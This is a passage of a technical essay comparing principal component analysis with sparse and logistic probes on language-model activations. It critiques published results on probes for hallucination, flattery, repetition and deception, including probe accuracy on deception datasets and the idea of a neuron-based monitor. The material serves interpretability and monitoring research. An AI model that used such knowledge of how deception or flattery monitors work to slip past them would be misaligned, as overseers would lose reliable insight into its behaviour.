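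The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes rare behaviours harder for PCA to find. With a gap of 20 and equal classes, the class difference adds 100 to B's variance, and B narrowly becomes the first component. If only one answer in ten is hallucinated, the same gap adds only 36, and A becomes the first component again. Components computed on a balanced test set can therefore differ from those computed on a model's ordinary traffic, even though B's AUROC is the same on both.

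When the within-class variance is equal in every direction, any gap between the classes is in principle large enough for the first component to align with the label direction. In practice, chance correlations among thousands of neurons also create directions of high variance. For independent noise of variance 1, a standard result in random-matrix theory is that the first component reveals the label direction only if the class difference adds more than about $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the variance in that direction, where $d$ is the number of neurons and $n$ is the number of examples. With 10,240 neurons and 2,000 examples, that threshold is 2.3, which for classes of equal size means a gap of about 3 standard deviations.

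At that gap, the best possible probe would have an AUROC of 0.98, while the first principal component would be close to chance. The mean-difference direction is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. Computed from the same 2,000 examples with their labels, it would reach about 0.88 on new data. Real neurons are correlated, so the exact figures don't carry over, but they give an idea of how much labels can help.

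### Where PCA has the advantage

PCA can do better than a small set of neurons when many neurons each carry a little information. Suppose 100 neurons each average +0.2 on hallucinated answers and −0.2 on correct ones, with independent noise of variance 1. One neuron has an AUROC of 0.61, and ten with equal weights reach 0.81. The direction that weights all 100 equally has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the class difference. Every direction orthogonal to it has a variance of 1, so it is the first principal component. It has an AUROC of 0.998, though it explains less than 5% of the total variance.

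PCA also works well when neurons carry the same signal. If two neurons share a signal of variance 1 and each adds independent noise of variance 0.1, the first component gives them nearly equal weights in every sample. An L1 probe may keep one neuron in one sample and the other in the next. Individual components can also be unstable when their variances are nearly equal, as happened with A and B after standardising. The plane they span is then more reliable than either component.

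PCA's most practical advantage is that it uses unlabelled activations, which are easy to collect. For *SAEBench*, a benchmark for methods that break activations into simpler parts, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) computed principal components from 200 million activations, whereas a typical hallucination dataset has a few thousand labelled answers. The same components can also be reused for any behaviour someone later wants to predict.

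### Three uses that involve different amounts of supervision

A researcher can run PCA on all the activations and train a logistic regression probe on the scores for the first few components. The labels determine the weights on the components and usually how many to keep, but not the components themselves. With A and B, keeping one component gives an AUROC of 0.5 and keeping both gives 0.92.

Dropping the low-variance components limits how much the probe can memorise. An L2 penalty on a probe that uses all the activations has a similar but milder effect. It shrinks the probe's use of low-variance directions most, but the probe can still use them if they predict the label well.

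If each example with the behaviour has a similar partner without it, the researcher can run PCA on the differences within pairs. Suppose the topic of the question accounts for 99 of A's 100 units of variance, and both members of a pair share the topic. Subtracting one from the other removes that part, so A's difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 2. B's difference has an average of 2 and a variance of 2, so its mean square is 6. If the researcher skips the centring step, the first component is B, with 75% of the total mean square.

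Centring the differences would prevent this, because it subtracts the average difference, which is what separates the classes. After centring, A and B both have a variance of 2, so PCA no longer favours B. Randomly swapping the order within each pair avoids the problem by making the average difference close to zero, so that centring removes little. Either way, building the pairs is a form of supervision. If the examples with the behaviour are also consistently longer than their partners, PCA will pick up length along with the behaviour.

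Wang and colleagues used an L1 probe, which is trained on labels, to choose neurons for repetition and flattery. They then standardised the neurons' values and ran PCA on those neurons alone. They use the leading components as a map of the internal states that go with each behaviour. They caution that a direction of high variance may not separate the classes, so they check their results against two directions that use labels, the weight vector of the L1 probe and the Fisher direction, $\Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. The Fisher direction corrects the difference between the class means for the variance and correlation within each class.

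PCA on selected neurons is still supervised if labels were used to choose the neurons, even though the PCA step uses none. If someone used all 2,000 examples to pick the 35 neurons with the largest mean differences between the classes from 348,160 neurons of pure noise, the first principal component of those 35 would have an AUROC of roughly 0.7 on the same examples. A clear separation of the classes on a plot of such components is therefore weak evidence if any of the plotted examples were used to choose the neurons.

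### Methods between PCA and selection

Supervised principal components is an older statistical method that combines variance with labels. It scores each neuron against the label, keeps those above a threshold and runs PCA on them. It would discard neuron A before the PCA step and keep neuron B. Wang and colleagues use a similar procedure but replace the single-neuron scores with a joint L1 fit, which can also keep neurons that are useful only in combination.

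Partial least squares keeps every neuron but finds the direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with the label. It then removes what that direction accounts for and repeats the search. For a yes-or-no label, the first direction is the mean-difference direction.

With unlimited data, that direction would be B. But with 2,000 examples, A's class averages typically differ by about 0.45 by chance, because A is so variable. A therefore gets a weight of 0.45 against 2 for B, which lowers the AUROC on new examples from 0.92 to about 0.72. Standardising first nearly eliminates this error. It helps here, unlike in the PCA example, because the class averages still differ mainly along B once the two variances are equal.

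### Results on 113 tasks

The broadest evidence on language models comes from a study that used the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as its sparse option, rather than neurons. An SAE is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. A latent is the strength of one of these directions on a given token.

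An SAE reconstructs activations better than PCA does with the same number of values per token, because it can use different directions for different tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, 64 fixed principal components left 52% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, while a standard SAE left 21% unexplained.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE latents make better probes. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a text mentions a living room. The labels describe the prompts rather than the model's subsequent behaviour. Their main results use the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, on the last token of each prompt.

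They trained five kinds of baseline probe on the full activation vectors:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- PCA followed by logistic regression without a penalty, keeping between 1 and 100 components
- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an example by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost
- a small neural network

For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference between the classes and trained an L1 logistic regression on them. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added.

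With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder conditions, where they expected the latents to have a greater advantage.

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No gain from SAE probes |
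| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No gain from SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better |
| Changed inputs | Translated or altered test prompts, on 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better |

In the living-room task, a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A unit that seems to detect a concept may therefore detect just one way of expressing it.

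The choice of baseline also mattered. When SAE probes and baseline probes both used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt raised this to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight. The paper describes a sample of 60 tasks for this experiment, but its results table lists 46. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46, so the changes are differences of only eight and five tasks.

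Among the five baselines, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC, so a penalised probe on the full vector was usually hard to improve on by dropping low-variance components or choosing a few latents. The study doesn't establish that PCA beats sparse selection, because it didn't test a probe on selected feed-forward neurons and didn't match the number of components to the number of latents.

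Another experiment kept the first 20 principal components of every token and joined them into one long vector. A probe on this vector has an average AUROC of 0.87 over the 46 tasks in the table, compared with 0.93 for logistic regression on the last token's full vector. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PCA, because the two probes also use different tokens.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap between SAEs and ordinary probes in artificial activations, where the true features are known. Logistic regression on the full vector averaged an F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Noisy labels or badly chosen tasks are therefore unlikely to fully explain why SAE probes performed poorly in language models.

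### Comparisons at equal size

A fair comparison between PCA and selected neurons would give each method the same number of inputs. The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues comes close. For each of 35 tasks, it ranks SAE latents, principal components or single coordinates of the residual stream by mean difference, keeps the top 1, 2 or 5, and trains a logistic regression on them.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, probes on residual-stream coordinates scored only 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The SAEs' lead over principal components grew substantially as the number of units rose from 1 to 5. This benchmark uses the labels to choose which components to keep, which favours PCA more than keeping the first few would. In the example of A and B, selecting by label would skip the first component and keep the second, which is B. The residual-stream score is a poor estimate of how neurons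 would score, because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the model.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared PCA with independent component analysis (ICA) on the same benchmark. ICA first equalises the variance in all directions, then looks for those along which activations are furthest from a normal distribution, for example because they are close to zero on most tokens and large on a few. With equal numbers of units, ICA consistently beat PCA in all three models tested. Neither method uses labels to form its directions, so the result suggests that high variance is a poor guide to which directions carry recognisable concepts.

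Neither benchmark study reports how well feed-forward neurons predict labels. Karvonen and colleagues compared neurons with principal components, but they measured how well a language model could guess where a unit is active from a written description of it. SAE latents did better than both on this measure. A search found no published test that compares principal components with the same number of neurons chosen with labels for predicting a behaviour such as hallucination or flattery.

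## What does explained variance say about a behaviour?

Researchers who run PCA on activations usually report how much of the variance the leading components explain. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that one component explains about half the variance of the neurons they selected for repetition, and nearly as much for flattery. Explaining a large share of the variance doesn't mean that a component predicts the behaviour well, or that the model relies on it to produce the behaviour, because the variance along a direction has two sources and only one of them is related to the label.

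### The part that comes from the label

The covariance split in the previous section applies to any single direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the variance is

$$v^\top S v = v^\top W v + \pi(1-\pi)\,g^2$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of positive examples and $g$ is the gap between the two class averages along $v$. The first term is the within-class variance and the second is the class-difference variance. Explained variance divides this sum by the total variance of the activations, whereas AUROC, by the earlier formula for normal distributions, depends only on $g$ divided by the within-class standard deviation.

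In the earlier example of neurons A and B, the class difference along B accounts for only about 1% of the total variance, but B has an AUROC of 0.92. Multiplying all of B's values by 10 raises its explained variance from 2% to 67% and leaves its AUROC unchanged.

A more useful quantity is the class difference as a share of the direction's own variance. With equal classes and normal distributions, each AUROC corresponds to one such share:

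| AUROC along the direction | Class difference as a share of the direction's own variance |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 73% |

Even when a direction separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.9, more than half of the variance along it comes from differences between examples of the same class.

A direction with more class-difference variance doesn't necessarily separate the classes better either. In the earlier example of answer length, one neuron tracks both length and hallucination, and the other tracks only length. Subtracting the second from the first separates the classes perfectly, but the resulting direction has only 1% of the total variance because nearly all the rest comes from length. The first neuron alone has 51% of the total variance and twice as much class-difference variance as the subtraction, but its AUROC is only 0.75.

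This is also why activations often vary little along the weight direction of a trained probe. Training favours directions along which the differences within each class cancel out, and those differences make up most of the variance in the activations.

### How much variance lies along a truth direction

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured these shares in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model nine sets of statements, with half the statements true and half false, and recorded the residual stream at the final full stop. They trained a logistic regression probe on each set to find a truth direction, and computed the share of variance along that direction and along the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. The figures below are for layer 25 of 32.

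| Statements | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| A city is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| How many of 2 cities are in a country | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| How many of 5 cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two such counts over 6 cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
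| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For one-step arithmetic, the truth direction explains 1% of the variance, and another direction explains more than 30 times as much. True and false equations still separate clearly along the truth direction. The first principal component of these activations would probably lie close to the higher-variance direction, so keeping only that component could lose most of the information about truth.

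The share of variance a direction explains is a poor guide to its probe's accuracy. Probes for two joined facts and for counts over two cities both reach an AUROC close to 1, although the first direction has nine times the variance share of the second. Counting over five cities has about the same share as one-step arithmetic, but its probe reaches only 0.82. Share and accuracy are loosely related across the nine sets, since the three sets with the largest shares are all easy to classify. This makes sense because a very large gap between the classes has to show up as variance, but a small share can belong to a good probe or a bad one.

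These percentages include variance within each class, so they are upper limits on the share due to the difference between classes. For the five-city statements, if the two classes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.82 would mean that this difference accounts for about 30% of the variance along the direction, or 0.3% of the total variance. The labels also describe statements that someone else wrote, so the percentages don't measure how much variance a behaviour of the model accounts for.

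### When a few tokens supply most of the variance

A direction can account for nearly all the variance for reasons unrelated to any label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the first component's share of the variance at every depth of Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model, using the residual stream on about 65,000 tokens of text. The share is 5% for the token embeddings that enter the first layer, rises to 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fifth, and stays above 90% for several more layers. In untrained copies of the model it is around 4 or 5% at every depth, so the large component comes from training.

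The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream on a few tokens, often including the first. Early feed-forward layers produce them, and they can be much the same whatever the text is about. They are linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, it can put most of its weight on a sink.

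A few tokens can dominate the variance because variance depends on squared distances from the average. Suppose a residual stream has 768 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. On one token in a hundred, one particular coordinate equals 1,000. That coordinate's variance becomes about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$, and the first principal component explains 93% of the total variance. On the other 99% of tokens, this coordinate varies no more than any other.

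The share of variance that the first component explains can depend heavily on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first position of each text cuts that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe that reads only answer tokens would also leave out this position. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without it.

The dominant component carries little information about the text's content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes probes trained on token-averaged activations for four text-classification tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of reviews and the topic of news stories. In a middle layer of Pythia-160M, probes on the full vectors averaged 79.2% accuracy. Accuracy was still 79.2% after the first component was removed, but only 38.6% with that component alone, compared with about 35% for random guessing.

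This is a problem for the common practice of keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance. In that layer of Pythia-160M, the first component alone explains 92%, so the rule would keep only that component and discard nearly everything the classifiers use. High explained variance can also be misleading for a reconstruction. One group of sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

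The first component does affect the model's predictions, though. Replacing its value with the overall average raised the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61, while doing the same along a random direction had no noticeable effect. But replacing it with the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60. The model's predictions evidently depend on this component being large at certain positions, but on this measure they depend little on how it varies between texts. A component can therefore be essential to the model's predictions even if it is nearly useless for telling texts apart.

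Explained variance can depend heavily on scale. Just before Pythia-160M converts its residual stream into predictions, a final normalisation step rescales each token's vector to a standard size. The first component explains 64% of the variance before this step and 6% after it. Normalisation keeps most of the information in each vector, but a token with very large values no longer stands out.

All these measurements are from the residual stream, so the percentages may not hold for feed-forward neurons. But the neurons that write massive activations may also have extreme values, so when running PCA on neurons, it is worth checking whether a handful of tokens or neurons produces the leading component.

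### PCA on neurons selected for a behaviour

Wang and colleagues avoid much of this irrelevant variance by running PCA only on the neurons that an L1 probe selected. Across 23 models, they report these averages for raw activations:

| | Repetition | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the selected set | 37 | 66 |
| Share of the first component | 53% | 47% |
| Share of the first three components | 80% | 73% |
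| Components needed for 90% | 17 | 9 |

The repetition column contains errors. In four models, the first three components are listed as explaining between 90% and 94% of the variance, yet the number of components needed to reach 90% is listed as between 9 and 21. Three should be enough, or slightly more where the 90% is rounded.

The counts for another four models fail a less obvious check. Components are ordered by decreasing variance, so the number needed to reach 90% is highest when the components after the first three share the remaining variance equally. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 20 selected neurons, and its first three components explain 88%. Splitting the remaining 12% equally over the other 17 components gives each one 0.7%, so at most three more are needed to pass 90%, for a total of six, but the table gives eight. The last column below shows the highest possible count for each model,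 allowing for rounding.

| Model | Neurons | First three components | Reported count for 90% | Highest possible count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Base | 43 | 94% | 21 | 3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base | 28 | 93% | 12 | 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 31 | 92% | 9 | 3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct | 34 | 90% | 13 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 88% | 9 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20 | 88% | 8 | 7 |
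| Gemma-2-27B-it | 34 | 87% | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 85% | 16 | 13 |

An appendix repeats the counts for three of these models without resolving the conflict. The shares and the counts may come from different versions of the data. The main text describes standardised inputs, while the appendix on PCA mentions only centring. If the shares came from centred data and the counts from standardised data, a few neurons with large activations could give the first components a high share even when the count is also high. Whatever the cause, at least one of the two repetition columns must be wrong for these eight models.

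The flattery columns pass both checks and are the better evidence. In these columns, the first component's share ranges from 18% in Gemma-2-2B to 86% in two Qwen models, and reaching 90% takes between 2 and 22 components. The uncertainty about standardisation still applies. Suppose 60 neurons vary independently, 59 with a variance of 1 and one with a variance of 60. If the data are only centred, the first component is essentially that one neuron and explains 50% of the variance, even though the neurons have nothing in common. If the data are also standardised, each component explains about 2%.

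The kind of input also matters. When Wang and colleagues used contribution scores instead of raw activations, the first component explained 29% of the variance for flattery in Qwen2.5-7B instead of 77%, and reaching 90% took 28 components instead of 3. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base, the first component's share rose from 35% to 53%. The selected neurons may also have differed between the two kinds of input, so we can't attribute these changes to the scores alone. Either way, the percentages describe one set of measurements and are not a fixed property of how a model represents flattery.

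### How selection raises the share

Some of the shared variance comes from how the neurons were chosen. Two neurons that both tend to have higher activations when the model flatters the user will be correlated over a dataset that mixes flattering and honest answers, even if they have nothing else in common. Keeping only neurons with positive weights, as Wang and colleagues do, strengthens this effect because most of the remaining neurons' activations then increase with the label.

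Suppose a set has 66 neurons, the average for flattery, and each has a gap of $g$ within-class standard deviations between the two class averages. The classes are equal in size, and within each class the neurons are independent. Any two neurons then have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{g^2/4}{1 + g^2/4}$$

After standardisation, the first component explains $(1 + 65r)/66$ of the variance:

| Gap $g$ | AUROC of each neuron | Share of the first component |
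|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 51% |

If the label were the only source of variation the neurons shared, each neuron would need an AUROC of about 0.90 by itself to reach the 47% that Wang and colleagues report. Many neurons in an L1 set are probably weaker than that, since the penalty can keep a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. If so, the label accounts for only part of the 47%, and the neurons also share some other source of variation, such as the topic or length of the answer. However, the L1 penalty also lowers the correlations among the selected neurons by leaving out near-duplicates.

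Three controls would show how large these effects are:

1. Run PCA on many random sets, matched to the selected set layer by layer, with the same examples and the same scaling. Their shares show how much neurons in those layers vary together anyway.
2. Shuffle the labels, repeat the whole L1 selection and run PCA on the neurons it picks. This shows how much shared variance the selection procedure creates when there is no real behaviour to find.
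3. Keep the selected neurons, subtract from each one its average within each class, and run PCA again. This removes the class difference and leaves only what the neurons share for other reasons.

The third control is needed because the other two don't isolate the effect of the true label. In the example with a gap of 2, this control would reduce the first component's share from 51% to about 1.5%, plus a little from chance correlations. If the share for flattery stayed near 47% under the same control, the label could not be the main reason the neurons vary together.

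Wang and colleagues list random neurons and shuffled labels among their robustness checks. The values for random neurons in their main results measure how closely the components of one model match those of another on the same examples. For flattery, the strongest correlation between two models' components averages 0.94 with the selected neurons and 0.37 with random ones. Selection therefore matters for the match between models, but these correlations don't show how much of the 47% comes from selection. The selected neurons would also be expected to match partly because they were chosen in both models to follow the same label.

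### What a high share does measure

If the first component explains a high share of the variance, the neurons in the set are redundant. They rise and fall together, so a few weighted sums can reconstruct most of their activity. The share doesn't depend on what makes them rise and fall. In the example with a gap of 2, the first component explains 51% of the variance and separates the classes almost perfectly. Suppose instead that all 66 neurons respond equally to the length of the answer, that length contributes as much variance as each neuron's own noise, and that the gap due to flattery is only 0.2. The first component again explains 51%, but its AUROC is 0.56.

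The published results for flattery don't show a clear link between redundancy and either accuracy or influence on behaviour. Across the 23 models, the share of variance explained by the first component has a correlation of 0.16 with Wang and colleagues' measure of how well the components separate the classes, and −0.35 with how strongly flattery responds to their interventions. Correlations of this size could easily arise by chance among 23 models, especially as many are closely related. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the first component explains 86% of the variance and the response to intervention is 0.02, one of the lowest in the study. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the first component explains 31% and the response is 0.47, the highest for flattery.

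Two components explain 90% of the variance of the 62 neurons selected in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This redundancy suggests that a monitor could read fewer neurons. To test whether a smaller subset predicts the behaviour as well, a researcher would have to train one probe on all 62 neurons and another on the subset, then compare their AUROCs on held-out answers.

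## What does it mean when a probe lines up with a principal component?

Researchers often compare a principal component with a probe trained to predict the same behaviour. If the two point the same way, the largest source of variance seems to be the behaviour itself rather than something incidental such as answer length. Wang and colleagues use this comparison to check their repetition and flattery components. The result depends on how one measures alignment, and some alignment can arise by chance.

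### Three measures that can disagree

Let $w$ be the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, and let $v_i$ be the $i$-th component, with variance $\lambda_i$. The number $a_i = w^\top v_i$ is the amount of component $i$ in the probe. There are three common measures of alignment:

- The cosine between the weights and component $i$ is $|a_i|$. It is 1 if they share a direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The sign doesn't matter, because a component's sign is arbitrary.
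- The share of squared weight inside the first $k$ components is $a_1^2 + \dots + a_k^2$.
- The correlation between the probe's scores and the component's scores is $|a_i|\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\big/\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2\lambda_j}$.

Suppose two components have variances of 100 and 1, and the probe's weights on them are 0.1 and 0.995. The probe's cosine with the first component is 0.1, so only 1% of its squared weight lies on that component. But the first component adds $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$ to the variance of the probe's scores, and the second adds $0.995^2 \times 1 = 0.99$. The first component therefore supplies about half the variance, and its correlation with the scores is 0.71. The correlation is never lower than the cosine for the first component.

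A change of units can also make the cosine differ from the correlation between the scores. For example, if two standardised neurons have a correlation of 0.8, and both the probe and the first component weight them equally, the cosine is 1. If the first neuron's activations are then multiplied by 10, the probe needs a tenth of the original weight on that neuron to give the same scores, while PCA gives the neuron nearly all the weight. The cosine falls to 0.18, but the correlation between the scores is still 0.95.

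### How much alignment arises by chance

In $d$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random unit vector is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, times its standard deviation, so two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$. The chance levels here come from calculations like this one, not from published results.

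| Dimensions | Example | Average absolute cosine | Level that 5% of random pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | Average set for repetition | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 66 | Average set for flattery | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | Residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A cosine of 0.1 is thus unremarkable in a selected set of neurons but far above chance in a residual stream.

A random direction has, on average, a share $k/d$ of its squared weight in the first $k$ components. This share can be large when $k$ is chosen to reach 90% of the variance. For flattery in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reaching 90% takes 20 of 78 components, so a random direction would have an average of 26% of its squared weight there.

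Of the measures of alignment, the correlation between the probe's scores and the component's scores has the highest chance level, because any weighting of the neurons picks up some of a high-variance component. For example, if the first of 66 components explains 47% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, scores from random weights have an average correlation of about 0.5 with the first component's scores.

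Keeping only neurons with positive weights raises the chance level of the cosine as well. Suppose the first component weights all $d$ neurons equally, as tends to happen when standardised neurons rise and fall together. Its cosine with the probe is then

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}} = \frac{\text{average of the weights}}{\text{root mean square of the weights}}$$

If the probe's weights are the absolute values of random standard normal numbers (a half-normal distribution), they have nothing to do with the behaviour. Their average is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and their root mean square is 1, so their cosine with a component whose weights are all equal is still about 0.80. If the component's weights are also random and half-normal, the average cosine is $0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.64$.

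### Different directions for the same label

Whether a probe lines up with a principal component also depends on how a researcher turns labels into a direction. In the earlier example of answer length, neuron A responds to both hallucination and length, and neuron B responds to length alone. The first component weights the two neurons almost equally because their activations change together as length changes.

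| Direction | Weight on A | Weight on B | Cosine with first component | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| A − B | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.01 | 1 |
| First component | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 |

On the same data, a researcher would find strong alignment with a principal component using the mean difference, but almost none using a well-trained probe.

Unlike the mean difference, the Fisher direction corrects for variation within each class, so it gives less weight to noisy directions. If each neuron in the example also had a little noise of its own, the Fisher direction would be close to A − B. Logistic regression approaches the Fisher direction when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the dataset is large. Otherwise, examples near the boundary between the classes influence the logistic regression direction most. A strong L2 penalty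 moves that direction towards the mean difference, so changing only the penalty can change how well a probe lines up with a component.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes each for deception, high-stakes situations and flattery in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two used the mean difference and three used logistic regression, with different ways of combining tokens. They display the cosines among the five directions as a colour map, but the AUROCs also show that the directions differ. These are the results for deception:

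| Direction | Tokens | Data like the training data | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Last | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Logistic regression | Last | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Mean difference | Average | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression | Average | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression | Learned weighting | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

AI Liar pairs identical answers with instructions that make them honest or deceptive, much like the training data, while in Roleplaying the answers differ. If two probes were applied to the same tokens and pointed in the same direction, they would rank the examples identically and have equal AUROCs. On the last token, logistic regression does better than the other probe on familiar data and clearly worse on Roleplaying, so their directions must differ enough to change the rankings. A component that lined up with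 one would not necessarily line up with the other.

Their logistic regression is also fitted to standardised activations, while the mean difference is computed from raw ones. Comparing the two directions by cosine requires dividing each logistic weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, so that both are in the same units.

### Why a large weight doesn't mean a strong signal

In the answer-length example, the best probe gives A and B weights of equal size, but B carries no information about hallucination and its weight only cancels length. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier trained on brain recordings can likewise give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) call that work the closest precedent for their study of probes in language models.

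To find which neurons carry the signal, we can compute each neuron's covariance with the probe's score instead of using its weight. In the example, the score A − B is 1 on hallucinated answers and 0 on correct ones. The covariance with the score is 0.25 for A and 0 for B, which is the right result because only A carries the signal.

Covariances describe what a particular probe's score tracks, so they identify the neurons that carry the behaviour only if the score tracks the behaviour well. For example, if we gave A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, the score would equal A, which rises with length. B would still have a large covariance with the score, because B also rises with length.

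A probe may likewise give a component weight because the component carries the signal or because it helps cancel something else. A component can also carry some of the signal even if the probe gives it almost no weight. In the example, the first component has an AUROC of 0.75, but its cosine with the perfect probe is 0.01.

### The alignment check in 23 models

Wang and colleagues plot the first two principal components for repetition and flattery, draw the logistic and Fisher directions on top, and conclude that these directions align with the main axis of separation between the classes. Such a plot can exaggerate alignment. A probe with a cosine of 0.06 with the first component and 0.02 with the second would have an arrow only 18° from the horizontal axis. If stretched to a visible length, the arrow would seem well aligned, even though 99.6% of the probe's squared weight lies outside the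 two plotted components.

For flattery, the paper also lists the cosine between the first component and the probe's direction in each model. The tables for repetition do not include it.

| Input | Average cosine | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Contribution scores | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

For raw activations, the average is below 0.10, the value random directions would give in sets of these sizes. Only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at 0.27, scores higher than 95% of random pairs, and about one model in 23 would do so by chance. On this measure, the published numbers do not support the conclusion the paper draws from its plots.

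The low cosines may come from differences in scale between the neurons' activations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first component explains 86% of the variance of 61 neurons, but its cosine with the probe is 0.03. If the neurons were standardised, this component would have to weight them all almost equally, apart from the sign, because no neuron's correlation with it can exceed 1. The probe's weights on these neurons are all positive under the paper's selection rule, so the cosine could be 0.03 only if many of the component's weights were negative and cancelled the positive ones. It seems more likely that the activations were only centred, and that a few neurons with large activations dominate the component. The probe needs only small weights on such neurons, as in the example where one neuron's activations were multiplied by 10.

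If so, the high explained variance for flattery may also come mostly from those few neurons. Publishing each neuron's weight in the first component would show whether it does.

Four of the raw-activation cosines, including the one for Gemma 3 4B, are 0.0000. In a set of 54 neurons, a random direction would have a cosine that close to zero only about three times in 10,000. Either these components depend on neurons that the probe gives almost no weight, or the zeros stand for missing values.

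The scores can still be closely correlated when the cosines are low. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the first component explains 86.1% of the variance and the first three explain 96.2%, so the second can explain at most 10.1%. If the probe and the first component use the same inputs, the correlation between their scores would be at least 0.64, even if the rest of the probe's weight were all on the second component.

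The contribution-score cosines are much higher, but so is the cosine expected by chance. Contribution scores are never negative and the probe's weights are positive, so if the component's weights are mostly positive too, we would expect a high cosine even if the two sets of weights were otherwise unrelated. Only six of the 23 models exceed 0.64, the average for two unrelated sets of half-normal weights. A better control would shuffle the probe's weights among the selected neurons many times and recompute the cosine with the actual component each time. If the real cosine were no higher than the shuffled ones, the alignment would reflect only the shared signs.

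Each model has the same number of selected neurons for both inputs, which suggests that one probe selected the neurons for both. If the paper also uses that probe's weights in both comparisons, one of the two sets of cosines compares a probe trained on one kind of input with principal components computed from the other.

### What nearly orthogonal probes show

Probes for different labels can be nearly at right angles even when the differences between the classes share a dominant component. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six contrasts in how a prompt is framed, such as whether an answer will be scored or a friend is asking casually. They wrote 200 prompt pairs for each contrast and trained a logistic regression on the residual stream at the last prompt token.

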